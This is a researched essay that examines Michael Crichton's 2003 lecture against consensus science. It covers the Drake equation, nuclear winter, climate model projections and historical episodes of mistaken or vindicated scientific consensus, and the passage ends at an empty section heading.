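# Michael Crichton's 2003 lecture "Aliens Cause Global Warming" and its case against consensus science

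## What Crichton said at Caltech and how the lecture spread

The American novelist Michael Crichton gave the lecture "Aliens Cause Global Warming" at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on 17 January 2003. It was about what happens to science when governments and campaigners want answers from it. Crichton argued that scientists had taken to presenting guesses as findings when the guesses served a good cause, and that they protected those guesses with what he called consensus science, treating agreement among scientists as a reason to accept a claim. His four cases were the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), nuclear winter, secondhand smoke and global warming.

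Crichton trained as a physician and, according to Harvard's news office, graduated from Harvard Medical School in 1969. He made his name with thrillers about technology that gets out of control. *Jurassic Park* was the most famous, and *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines, had come out two months before the lecture. Caltech invited him as an artist, through its Michelin lecture series. By Caltech's account, the designer Bonnie Cashin founded the series in 1992 to bring the arts and the sciences together, and its speakers have included the playwright Tom Stoppard and the painter David Hockney.

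Adam Sears (2003), in the student newspaper *The California Tech*, described a packed auditorium and considerable pushback, much of it about nuclear winter. Crichton had attacked the astronomer Carl Sagan, and one listener stood up to defend Sagan's scientific objectivity from first-hand knowledge. Both Sears and the campus newsletter *Caltech 336* (2003) give the title as a question, "Do Aliens Cause Global Warming?", which became a statement in the printed version. Sears also reported that Crichton called Sagan a "phenomenally gifted propagandist" and dismissed peer review, the checking of papers by other experts before publication, as worthless. Neither remark is in the printed text, which is the version people have argued over since.

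### From SETI to global warming in four steps

Crichton begins the printed text of *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003) by saying that he means the title seriously, and that belief in extraterrestrials prepared the way for belief in global warming.

In 1960, the astronomer Frank Drake spent two weeks listening for alien radio signals in West Virginia. That work led to the Drake equation, which multiplies several factors to estimate how many detectable civilizations exist in our galaxy. Crichton held that nobody could know the values of these factors and that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) was therefore a religion. Other scientists thought SETI was harmless and rather fun, and they hardly reacted to it. Crichton said that by letting it pass, they accepted "a loosening of the definition of what constituted legitimate scientific procedure," and the rest of his lecture builds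 on that reaction.

Crichton's next example of loosened scientific standards was nuclear winter, the predicted cooling of the Earth by smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war. A 1983 paper in *Science*, known as TTAPS after its five authors' initials, estimated the size of the effect. Crichton compared the calculation to Drake's, but he spent at least as long on the publicity. Sagan announced the result in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, a big conference in Washington followed the next day, and the formal papers came out months later. To Crichton, this was how companies sell products. Physicists who thought the science was poor mostly kept quiet because they didn't want to appear to favor nuclear war. At the conference, the biologist Paul Ehrlich defended the findings by citing the large number of scientists who agreed with them. Crichton interrupted his story at this point to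 attack the idea of scientific consensus.

Crichton saw the same pattern in the case of secondhand smoke, this time led by a government agency. In 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) attributed about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year among American nonsmokers to other people's smoke. Crichton called the analysis behind the figure "openly fraudulent science." He still thought the restrictions on smoking were good policy, a point that both his admirers and his critics tend to leave out. "I don't want people smoking around me," he said. He objected that the EPA had learned that cheating works.

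Global warming completed the progression, but Crichton said he would not go over the details. He instead described a pattern of behavior in which researchers gloss over uncertainties, grants go to those who deliver the findings a patron wants, and anyone who holds out gets called a "skeptic" in quotation marks or a flunky of industry. He objected to how heavily climate scientists relied on computer models. He also complained that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had cut cautious sentences from the draft of its 1995 report and replaced them with a finding of human influence.

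These criticisms all concern the conduct of climate science. Crichton did not identify errors in the temperature record or the physics of greenhouse gases. He said that a properly rigorous study of land temperatures would tell us how much faith to place in global warming, which leaves open the possibility that such a study would strongly support it.

Crichton gave little historical evidence that each of his four cases led to the next. He named no researcher, journal or agency that relaxed its standards over nuclear winter because SETI had been held to low ones, and it is hard to see what either has to do with the EPA's work on tobacco. He only pointed out similarities between the episodes, which he presented in chronological order. Alden Griffith, in *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* (2011), written for the climate website Skeptical Science, called this guilt by association and added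 that Crichton established neither the association nor the guilt. Griffith seems to be right about the association, but any of the four cases could still be bad science regardless of the others.

### Three claims that do not depend on one another

Crichton moved among three general claims without marking where one stopped and the next began.

Crichton argued that if the inputs to a calculation are guesses, the output is meaningless, however scientific the formula looks. "An expression that can mean anything means nothing," he said, and he applied this to the Drake equation and to nuclear winter. He also argued that agreement among scientists counts for nothing, because science needs only one investigator with results that others can reproduce. He backed this with episodes from the history of medicine and geology in which most experts were wrong for decades. Finally, he said that nobody should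 spend money based on a model that runs to the year 2100, since even a model with perfect physics would get society wrong, just as a New Yorker in 1900 who worried about the year 2000 would have worried about horse manure.

A reader can accept any of these claims and reject the other two. The EPA's analysis of secondhand smoke, whatever its faults, drew on eleven studies of actual people, not an equation filled with guesses. And when Crichton discussed SETI, he accused nobody of hiding behind a consensus. The lecture gains much of its force from running the claims together, because a listener who has laughed at the Drake equation is already half persuaded when Crichton turns to climate models. But each claim needs its own evidence, and that evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

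### Lomborg and the research institute

Towards the end of the lecture, Crichton imagined his audience asking why it mattered that some scientists had overstated their case. He answered by citing the treatment of Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician whose book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* argued that campaigners exaggerate many environmental problems.

Crichton said that critics claimed Lomborg had no standing because he was not an earth scientist, and that some wanted his editor at Cambridge University Press fired. By Crichton's account, *Scientific American* ran eleven pages against the book, gave Lomborg a page and a half to reply, and threatened him with a copyright claim when he posted the criticisms on his own website with detailed answers. Crichton concluded that the charge against Lomborg was heresy and that *Scientific American* had played the role of the church against Galileo.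 He said the affair had made him wonder whether postmodern critics were right after all that science is only another form of power.

Some of Crichton's complaint about Lomborg's treatment is fair. Even Henry Farrell (2004), in *Science and pseudoscience*, a scathing post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, granted that people who dissent from a prevailing view risk becoming pariahs. Yet Crichton defended none of Lomborg's figures. He argued that nine factual errors were few for eleven pages of criticism, and a reader in the MetaFilter discussion *When did skeptic become a dirty word?* (2004) made the obvious reply that it depends on which nine. Farrell also noticed that Crichton had left out Lomborg's actual position. Lomborg accepts that global warming is real, and he disputed the cost and usefulness of the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut emissions. That makes him an awkward example of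 a persecuted dissenter for a lecture that compares belief in global warming to belief in aliens. Crichton also defended the book by pointing out that it had passed peer review by three earth scientists, although Sears heard him call peer review worthless.

As a remedy, Crichton proposed an independent research institute that would pool money from industry, government and private donors so that investigators would not know who was paying them. The institute would fund more than one team on each question, and every team would know in advance that others would check its results. The people who decided how to gather data would often not gather it themselves, and a third group would analyze it. For climate research in particular, he wanted to separate those who build the models from those who verify them.

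Crichton presented this proposal as an extension of the double-blind drug trial. The analogy is loose, because patients and doctors in a drug trial do not know who received the drug, whereas Crichton's researchers would know everything about their experiment except who funded it. In *More Crichton Out Loud*, a post for the History News Network, Oscar Chamberlain (2004) described the passage on consensus as close to lying but called the research proposal worth considering.

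A participant in *Aliens cause global warming, says Crichton*, a 2003 thread on the Straight Dope message board, asked what a single institute would add in a country that already had many separate funders and a National Academy of Sciences to review the results. The objection has some merit, because having many funders gives some protection against the bias of any one of them. A single pool of funding would let whoever runs it choose the questions and teams, and Crichton did not say who that would be. His other suggestions are easier to defend, because existing funders could pay for rival teams or outside verification of models without a new institute.

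### How the text travelled

The lecture reached the web within the year. The copy discussed in the Straight Dope thread was on the site of the Science & Environmental Policy Project (SEPP). According to The New Atlantis (2004), SEPP's president was S. Fred Singer, an emeritus professor of environmental sciences and the author of a book disputing the case for global warming. The person who started the thread supposed that SEPP carried the text because it suited the group's position, but did not know whether Crichton had any connection with SEPP. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom the lecture describes as downgrading nuclear winter to "nuclear autumn," also kept a copy on his Stanford website, with the SEPP address still at the top.

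Most of the early dated evidence of the lecture's spread comes from a five-week period almost a year after Crichton gave it. A blogger quoted the lecture in *Who Knew?* (2003) on 16 December. *Another Crichton Speech* (2003), posted on 27 December, credits the conservative commentator Hugh Hewitt with passing the lecture on. By 3 January 2004, the link site Arts & Letters Daily had picked it up and sent MetaFilter's readers to it. Three days later, a subscriber copied it from Crichton's official website to the nettime mailing list. Farrell's attack followed on 20 January.

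The most likely reason for the delay is a second speech. In September 2003 Crichton addressed the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco on how to tell truth from propaganda, under the title *The Greatest Challenge Facing Mankind* (2003). Chamberlain and *Another Crichton Speech* both describe reading an earlier Crichton speech, almost certainly this one, before the Caltech lecture.

By 14 October 2004, when a government web archive captured the page, a subcommittee of the US House Resources Committee was hosting the full text of Crichton's lecture. The subcommittee dealt with energy and minerals, not SETI or cigarettes, so its interest must have been in global warming, the one case whose findings Crichton had declined to discuss. The newsletter *The Great Ideas Online*, which had no stake in climate policy, also ran the lecture in full in January 2005.

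By then Crichton had turned the theme into fiction. HarperCollins published his thriller *State of Fear* on 7 December 2004, with a first printing of 1.5 million copies. In the novel, eco-terrorists stage natural disasters to frighten the public about global warming. It has graphs, footnotes and a twenty-page bibliography. Crichton wrote in an afterword that the causes and extent of climate change were largely unknown, and in an appendix he compared the politics of the subject to eugenics and to Lysenkoism, the Soviet state's imposition of a false biology. He had already brought up Lysenko and Nazi euthanasia in the Caltech lecture, in the passage on nuclear winter.

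Several scientists whose papers the novel cites protested that it distorted those papers. David Sandalow (2005), in *Michael Crichton and Global Warming*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, reasonably asked Crichton to put anything serious he had to say about climate science in nonfiction and submit it to peer review.

On 28 September 2005, Crichton testified before the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, whose chairman, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, had called catastrophic global warming a hoax. According to the official record, *The Role of Science in Environmental Policy Making* (2007), Inhofe said that he had tried to make *State of Fear* required reading for the committee and that its footnotes were "incontrovertibly scientific." Senator James Jeffords of Vermont asked why a fiction writer was a key witness weeks after Hurricane Katrina.

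Crichton took his request to the senators from the closing part of his Caltech lecture. In his testimony (2005), he said that an assertion merits general acceptance only if others can verify it independently. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *Senate Hearing Demonstrates Wide Disagreement About Climate Change* (2005) that he considered climate research less rigorous than medical testing but did not want the country to ignore climate change.

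The objections that day were mostly to Crichton as a witness. Senator Hillary Clinton complained that his views had not gone through peer review, and Senator Barbara Boxer objected that nobody can make policy from a novel. The climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Michael Mann, in *Inhofe and Crichton* (2005), remarked that it was odd to ask a science fiction writer for science facts. Grist's *Novelist Michael Crichton testifies before Senate on climate change* added that he had never practised medicine and had no background in climate science. These objections don't show whether his arguments were sound, but they do bear on how much weight the committee should have given to his word.

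The lecture circulated again soon after Crichton died on 4 November 2008. *The Wall Street Journal* printed an excerpt, and on 15 November the blog Fabius Maximus recommended the whole speech in a post titled *Aliens cause global warming* (2008). On 9 December 2009 the Science and Public Policy Institute (SPPI), a group that opposed climate regulation, put it first in a collection, *Three Speeches by Michael Crichton* (2009). Griffith responded to the lecture in 2011 because its arguments still came up often in critiques of climate science.

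## Numbers built from uncertain quantities: the Drake equation, nuclear winter and climate models

Crichton's complaint about guesswork covered both the Drake equation and nuclear winter. It comes down to four steps:

1. Nobody can know the values of the factors in the calculation.
2. Anyone who uses it must therefore fill it in with guesses, which only express the guesser's prejudices.
3. Guesses can vary without limit, so the result can take any value.
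4. A result that can take any value means nothing.

Crichton said of the Drake equation that "none of the terms can be known," and he denied that anyone could make even an informed guess about how many planets with life have inhabitants that choose to communicate. One measurable term is enough to disprove the first claim. His conclusion might still hold, because the equation multiplies its terms, and one that nobody can estimate can make the whole product unreliable.

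### The Drake equation, factor by factor

Drake drew up the equation in 1961 as an agenda for a small meeting on SETI. In his form it reads:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilizations in our galaxy that we could detect. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) chose a range for each factor that roughly represents what scientists know.

| Factor | Meaning | Range used by Sandberg and colleagues |
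|---|---|---|
| R | new stars per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | fraction of those planets where life begins | almost 0 to 1 |
| fi | fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | fraction of intelligent civilizations that we could detect | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | years for which a civilization stays detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

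Crichton used a variant that replaces R with the number of stars in the galaxy and L with the fraction of a planet's life during which a civilization exists. The two versions give the same result if stars form at a steady rate R and last T years. The galaxy then holds R × T stars, and a civilization that lasts L years exists for a fraction L/T of that time, so T cancels when the two are multiplied.

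The claim that none of these factors can be known was already wrong in 2003. Astronomers had been finding planets around other stars since the 1990s, and Sandberg and colleagues report that different methods now give a value of fp close to 1. Astronomers also know the rate of star formation to within a factor of about ten.

Crichton's case was much stronger for the terms covering life and intelligence. The chance that life begins on a planet depends on how much suitable material the planet has, how long that material lasts, and how often life starts in a given volume of it per year. Sandberg and colleagues put the uncertainty about the available time at a factor of a thousand. The volume of suitable material is uncertain by at least twenty powers of ten, because the right conditions might exist throughout an ocean or only in a thin film on warm rock. The rate is even more uncertain. If life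 needs long molecules to fall into the right order by chance, it could be so rare that it happened nowhere else in the observable universe. Life's early appearance on Earth is weak evidence about the rate, since planets where life never began have no observers. Even where life begins, its genetic system might not be flexible enough to evolve intelligence in the time available.

Published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million. Sandberg and colleagues quote Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, complaining, much as Crichton did, that each scientist brings his own prejudices to the problem.

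### A wide range is not a meaningless one

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show what goes wrong when people multiply best guesses. Suppose the chance of a civilization arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, each with a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilizations. The chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which would make a silent sky astonishing.

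Now suppose that each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each still averages 0.1, and the average number of civilizations is still 100. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine values at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs. The average stays at 100 because a few runs with high values throughout produce thousands of civilizations. In half the runs, the expected number is below nine.

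The real factors show the same effect more strongly. With the ranges in the table, the mean number of civilizations is 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

This supports a good deal of Crichton's criticism. A point estimate is a single best guess that doesn't show how uncertain it is, so putting one into the equation treats the guess as certain. People who multiplied such numbers and announced a galaxy full of civilizations were claiming knowledge that nobody had. But Crichton was wrong to conclude that the equation is meaningless. When the calculation includes the uncertainty, it shows that an empty galaxy should not surprise us. It also shows which factor most needs research.

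Crichton could have replied that the ranges are guesses too. In a web guide to the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg accepts the description "armchair astrobiology" but argues that the conclusion does not depend on his own ranges. When he and his coauthors drew values at random from other people's published estimates, which tend to be optimistic, they still found a 30% chance that we are alone. When they set every factor except the origin of life to its most optimistic published value, the chance was 41%. The exact figure of 52% therefore deserves little trust, but the broad conclusion holds for anyone who accepts that life might be extremely rare.

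### Whether SETI is science

Crichton argued that the Drake equation cannot be tested "and therefore SETI is not science." But a search for signals does not depend on the equation. An astronomer who points a radio telescope at a star tests whether a transmitter above a certain strength is broadcasting from there, and the result can be negative. In Crichton's account of Drake's 1960 search, a signal came in and turned out to be false, so someone must have checked it. Crichton also cited forty years without a discovery as a reason not to believe in aliens, but the lack of a discovery is evidence against them only if the searches could have found something.

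The failure to detect alien signals so far is weak evidence that we are alone. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that finding nothing at 1,000 stars would raise the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to only 53%. Other civilizations could detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions from about 59 light-years away, a tiny distance in a galaxy some 100,000 light-years across. The apparent absence of alien settlements could raise the figure to 99.6%, but only if we assume that some civilizations would spread between the stars.

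No practical search could disprove the claim that intelligent aliens exist somewhere. Crichton was right that anyone who firmly believes this has gone beyond the evidence, but SETI researchers can search for aliens without believing they exist.

### The nuclear winter "equation"

Crichton said that TTAPS, the 1983 paper on nuclear winter, rested on another equation, "never specifically expressed," and he then supplied one. It multiplied the number of warheads by their size, the height of the explosions, the flammability of the targets and several other things, ending in "and so on." He called its similarity to the Drake equation striking, although he had written it himself.

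*Nuclear winter* (1983), by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, describes a different procedure. Turco and his colleagues took models that scientists had built to study volcanic eruptions and applied them to a range of possible wars. For each war they estimated the smoke and dust, then calculated how much sunlight would get through and how far the land would cool. Errors in such a model do not simply multiply. For example, once smoke blocks nearly all the sunlight, doubling the smoke makes little difference.

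The main case was a 5,000-megaton war. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, put the predicted land temperature at about −20°C a month after the war. Crichton called this a "limited" war, although it involved more than 10,000 explosions, and he reported a global temperature drop of more than 35°C, three times greater than in any ice age. The calculated drop of about 35°C was for land. The oceans hold so much heat that the planet as a whole would cool far less, so his comparison with the global cooling of an ice age was unfair.

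The TTAPS paper's summary called its results "necessarily imprecise". But in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Sagan (1983) drew from them the "apparently inescapable conclusion" that governments must cut their nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. At the time, the calculation rested on a one-dimensional model, which tracks how the atmosphere varies with height but not from place to place. Crichton had good reason to say that the policy went further than the science supported.

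Better models soon reduced the predicted cooling. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, found that the temperature changes would be more like the arrival of autumn than winter. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions very improbable but still expected serious harm. Browne (1990) reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* that the TTAPS scientists had lowered their own estimates. Crichton presented this as a scare that faded along with the media's attention, but scientists had also improved the calculation and corrected the answer.

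Researchers made less progress on the smoke itself. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in *Nature*, concluded that published estimates of the smoke varied so widely that the effects on the climate could be fairly minor or massive. Crichton made a similar objection in his lecture 16 years later.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, oil wells in Kuwait began to burn. Sagan said on the television program *Nightline* that the effects would resemble those of the 1815 eruption of Tambora, which led to a "year without a summer." He expected crop failures in South Asia and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

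Sagan was wrong. Discover (1992) reported that temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal, but the Asian monsoon did not fail. Most of the smoke rose only about two miles, far below the stratosphere, where smoke can linger because no rain washes it out. The smoke was also paler than expected, so sunlight heated it less and it rose less, and it mixed readily with water. He later acknowledged the error in *The Demon-Haunted World*, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Carl Sagan*.

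Crichton rightly called the episode a media embarrassment for nuclear winter. But it also counts against his claim that such calculations are meaningless, because a meaningless forecast could not have failed. British and German teams with more detailed simulations had expected local cooling and a normal monsoon, which is roughly what happened. Researchers learned from the fires which of their assumptions about smoke to revise. The fires could not settle what would happen after a nuclear war, because they produced less than 1% of the smoke researchers expected from one, and it came from oil wells instead of burning cities.

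### What researchers now dispute

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues applied modern climate models to the problem. Scouras and colleagues report that Robock's group found that smoke from a large war between the United States and Russia would cause global cooling of seven to eight degrees Celsius lasting for years, and that smoke from a war between India and Pakistan would cause cooling of about 1.25 degrees.

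Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged the India–Pakistan result in 2018. They modeled the same war with the same climate model as an earlier study that had found up to 1.6 degrees of cooling, but they simulated the fires in detail and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about how much burnable material a city contains and whether the fires would merge into a firestorm strong enough to drive smoke into the stratosphere. Robock and two coauthors objected that the Los Alamos fire was not typical of fires in a densely populated city. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then ran their own simulation and found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than in the earlier study.

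*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) connects the dispute to the scientists' employers. University researchers have mostly found severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. The pattern would not have surprised Crichton, who worried about who pays for research. But the result from Livermore, which is also a weapons laboratory, does not fit the pattern neatly. Nor can anyone estimate how much of a city would burn from knowing who employs a scientist.

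Congress asked for an independent assessment, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modeling of its own. It concluded that uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosions to the effects on society, and that fires and their emissions are among the least certain steps. It also criticized earlier studies for assuming far more warheads than countries now have, and wanted modeling groups to run comparable cases to find out where they differ.

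Crichton said that nobody knows how much smoke burning cities would produce, and that is still true. But according to Ross, scientists largely agree that a lot of smoke in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet substantially, and disagree about whether that much smoke would reach it. This question is much narrower than Crichton's "meaningless formula" suggests, and researchers can work on it by studying fires.

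### Weather forecasts and climate projections

Crichton asked why anyone should believe a climate prediction that runs for a hundred years when "nobody believes a weather prediction twelve hours ahead." Most people do rely on twelve-hour forecasts, and with good reason. His bigger mistake was to treat weather forecasting and climate prediction as the same kind of problem.

A weather forecast starts with the current state of the atmosphere and calculates what it will do next. Small errors in the starting measurements grow, and after about two weeks the details of the forecast are useless. A climate projection estimates how long-term averages will change when something alters the balance between the heat the Earth absorbs and the heat it gives off. It doesn't predict the weather on a particular day. Someone in New York can know in January that July will be warmer without knowing whether it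 will rain on 20 July.

Natural swings such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can hide or exaggerate a climate trend for years, which makes a single decade harder to project than a half century. Griffith therefore oversimplified a little when he said, in his reply for Skeptical Science, that weather is chaotic and climate is not.

Crichton also claimed that people no longer judged climate models by how well they reproduce real data. The climate scientist Michael Mann, posting as "mike" in *Michael Crichton's State of Confusion II* (2004), pointed out that the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a 54-page chapter on comparing models with data. The reply is correct but doesn't go far enough, because modelers can adjust a model to match past data. Comparing a published projection with later observations is a harder test.

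In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with it. Some of the rest were based on the wrong emissions. The climate scientist James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, was too warm largely because he assumed more methane and more of the gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans than people went on to release. The researchers therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra trapped heat, and on that measure 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

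This is good evidence that the models get the overall warming about right, but not that they can predict rainfall in a particular region, which is harder. One of the four authors was Gavin Schmidt, a climate modeler who had criticized Crichton in 2005, so the study was not the fully separate verification that Crichton wanted. But the old projections were in print and the temperature records are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. Crichton could have started it himself in 2003, when some of the projections were about thirty years old.

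### What people in 1900 could not foresee

Crichton's best argument about climate models was that even if they "get the science spot-on, they can never get the sociology." To show that predicting society a century ahead is hopeless, he listed dozens of things that he said would have meant nothing to a person in 1900, from antibiotics to email. He was wrong to include radio and movies, which already existed, but nobody in 1900 could have described the economy of 2000.

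Griffith answered that climate models calculate what would happen to the climate under different assumptions about population, emissions and land use, and are not meant to predict the world of 2100. This is a good defense of the models, but anyone deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions still has to judge which of those futures is likely. The study by Hausfather and colleagues partly supports Crichton here, since wrong assumptions about emissions made several projections inaccurate even though their physics was sound.

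Crichton's other example was Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who defended nuclear winter by appealing to consensus. Ehrlich had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Crichton dated the prediction to 1960, but it comes from *The Population Bomb*, published in 1968. Crichton was right that famine on that scale never came, in large part because of the new crop varieties and farming methods of the green revolution, which Ehrlich had badly underestimated.

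Crichton's population example has held up less well. He mocked climate modelers for expecting 11 billion people by 2100, when some people by then thought the right number was 7 billion and falling. The world passed 8 billion in 2022, and in 2024 the United Nations projected about 10.2 billion for 2100.

This also doesn't mean that the world of 2100 is not "even worth thinking about," as Crichton put it. The green revolution grew out of years of research by people worried about future food supplies. And not everyone around 1900 worried only about horses. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees Celsius. Today's best estimate is about three. Arrhenius was much further off about society, because he thought people would take thousands of years to add that much.

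## Whether agreement among scientists is evidence: medical history and secondhand smoke

Crichton conflated three claims about consensus: that agreement doesn't make a claim true, that "the work of science has nothing whatever to do with consensus," and that people invoke a consensus only "where the science is not solid enough." Hardly anyone disputes the first, but it doesn't imply the other two.

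Oscar Chamberlain wrote in a post for the History News Network that a scientific consensus does not prove a claim but generally indicates where the best science stands. He added in the comments that officials without scientific training can find out what most specialists think but have little hope of spotting the next Galileo.

### Childbed fever, pellagra and continental drift

Crichton's first example of a mistaken consensus was childbed fever, an infection that killed women after they gave birth. Alexander Gordon in 1795, Oliver Wendell Holmes in 1843 and Ignaz Semmelweis in the late 1840s all argued that it was contagious or preventable, and Crichton said the consensus was against each of them. He was broadly right. Semmelweis worked in a Vienna maternity clinic where doctors went from autopsies to deliveries. In 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the death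 rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848. Many leading obstetricians still rejected his explanation.

Crichton got several details wrong. He said the consensus dismissed Semmelweis as a Jew, but Semmelweis was a Catholic. His post in Vienna ran out in 1849 and his superior declined to renew it. Several of the city's most eminent doctors supported him, though he published no full account of his work until 1861. Gordon did show that midwives and doctors carried the infection, but the cure Crichton credited him with was heavy bloodletting. One woman in six died in the worst months at the worst hospitals, but the usual risk of childbirth was lower. Maternity hospitals widely adopted antiseptic methods in the 1880s, so the delay, though still terrible, was closer to 90 years than to Crichton's 125.

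Crichton was more accurate about pellagra, a disease that causes rashes, diarrhea and dementia. Joseph Goldberger produced it in prisoners by restricting their diet, then exposed himself to patients' blood and scabs without catching it. Many doctors still believed a germ caused it. But Goldberger was an insider who ran the investigation for the US Public Health Service. As Crichton said, southern states resisted the finding partly because it implied a need for social reform.

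Most geologists wrongly rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for about fifty years. Alden Griffith, in his reply for Skeptical Science, wrote that Wegener had no good mechanism to move the continents and no evidence that they were moving. Griffith was right about the mechanism but understated the evidence, because Wegener had found matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Surveys of the ocean floor later supplied much of what was missing, and most geologists changed their minds during the 1960s. Crichton said geologists took fifty years to see what any schoolchild sees, but a schoolchild sees only that two coastlines fit together, which could be a coincidence.

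### The dissenters who were wrong

These three cases show that specialists can be wrong for a long time, but not how often this happens. To show that, Crichton would also have needed to count the dissenters who were wrong.

Lists of vindicated dissenters tend to include many people who don't belong on them. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed geniuses and found that only about a third fit that description. Arrhenius, the chemist who calculated the warming from carbon dioxide, did not. His examiners barely passed his thesis on electrically charged atoms, but top chemists were soon competing to work with him. Most of the others who didn't fit faced doubt only briefly or belonged to a sizable minority. Alexander's check was informal and relied on short biographies, but the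 list's compiler had picked these cases to make the opposite point.

Dissenters who turn out to be wrong can also do great harm. The biologist Peter Duesberg argued from 1987 that HIV does not cause AIDS. By Crichton's standard, he was a skeptic whom the consensus had treated badly. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, took such views seriously, and his government delayed providing effective drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

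### How a result comes to be accepted

Crichton said that science needs only one investigator with reproducible results. But other people have to reproduce those results and agree that they got the same ones. John Timmer, science editor of the technology site Ars Technica, made a similar point in an essay summarized by BITSS in *Scientific consensus has gotten a bad reputation*. He argued that each scientific community sets its own standards for good evidence. Biologists will accept a result two standard deviations (a measure of random scatter) from what chance alone would predict, while physicists ask for five.

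The cancer surgeon David Gorski, writing for Science-Based Medicine, went further and said that science is "all about coming to a consensus," provided the consensus rests on evidence. His best example is the discovery that bacteria cause most ulcers of the upper intestine. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren first reported the bacteria in 1983, against the accepted view. By 1992 several studies had confirmed the bacteria's role and doctors were changing their treatments, which is fast considering how long clinical trials take. Gorski also calls hatred of consensus the mark of a crank, but that doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular dissenter is right.

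So the claim that consensus has nothing to do with science is wrong, though it contains some truth. A researcher who is testing a theory should look at the evidence, not at how many colleagues believe it. But researchers can't retest everything they rely on and mostly start from what their field already accepts.

### Why people appeal to consensus

Crichton pointed out that nobody says "the consensus of scientists agrees that E=mc2." Griffith replied that physicists once had to build a consensus on that too, since Einstein proposed it largely on theoretical grounds and strong direct proof took almost three decades. More simply, people mention a consensus when somebody outside the field disputes the claim. Some people deny that HIV causes AIDS, for example, so doctors mention the consensus even though the evidence is strong.

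For this reason, the historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of climate papers from 1993 to 2003 for *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, an essay that *Science* published in December 2004. Three quarters accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that humans were warming the climate, and none disagreed. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position. Her survey counters the claim that climate scientists were divided, but it doesn't show that they were correct. A paper that assumes human-caused warming to study its effects adds no new evidence for it.

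*Dispelling myths and silently shaping progress* (Pidcock, 2014) describes a later and larger count, in which John Cook and colleagues went through 12,000 studies and found that 97% of those that expressed a view agreed that humans were causing warming. About two thirds of the abstracts expressed no view, so the 97% is a share of the papers that took a side, although people often quote it as a share of scientists.

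Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, conceded part of Crichton's complaint in a 2024 editorial, *Convergence and consensus*. He worried that the public takes "consensus" to mean a poll of opinions, and preferred to talk about how different lines of evidence converge. Talking about evidence this way would have improved Paul Ehrlich's defense of nuclear winter, which relied on the number of scientists who agreed.

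### The 1995 climate report

Crichton's most specific charge against the climate consensus was that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cut cautious sentences from the draft of its 1995 report. He quoted one stating that no study had "positively attributed all or part of observed climate changes to anthropogenic causes."

Ben Santer, the chapter's lead author, did revise the draft after a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, in response to comments from governments and other reviewers. The IPCC's leaders said that its rules required authors to take such comments into account. Crichton left out the start of the draft sentence, which said that some studies had claimed to detect a significant change in climate. The final report's summary still warned that scientists' ability to measure human influence on climate was limited, just before its finding that "the balance of evidence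 suggests" such an influence.

But Crichton had some reason to be uneasy. Government delegates in Madrid argued over the wording of the summary, down to the adjective "discernible." An outsider learns less from a sentence that delegates have negotiated than from researchers who reached the same conclusion separately.

### When agreement should persuade an outsider

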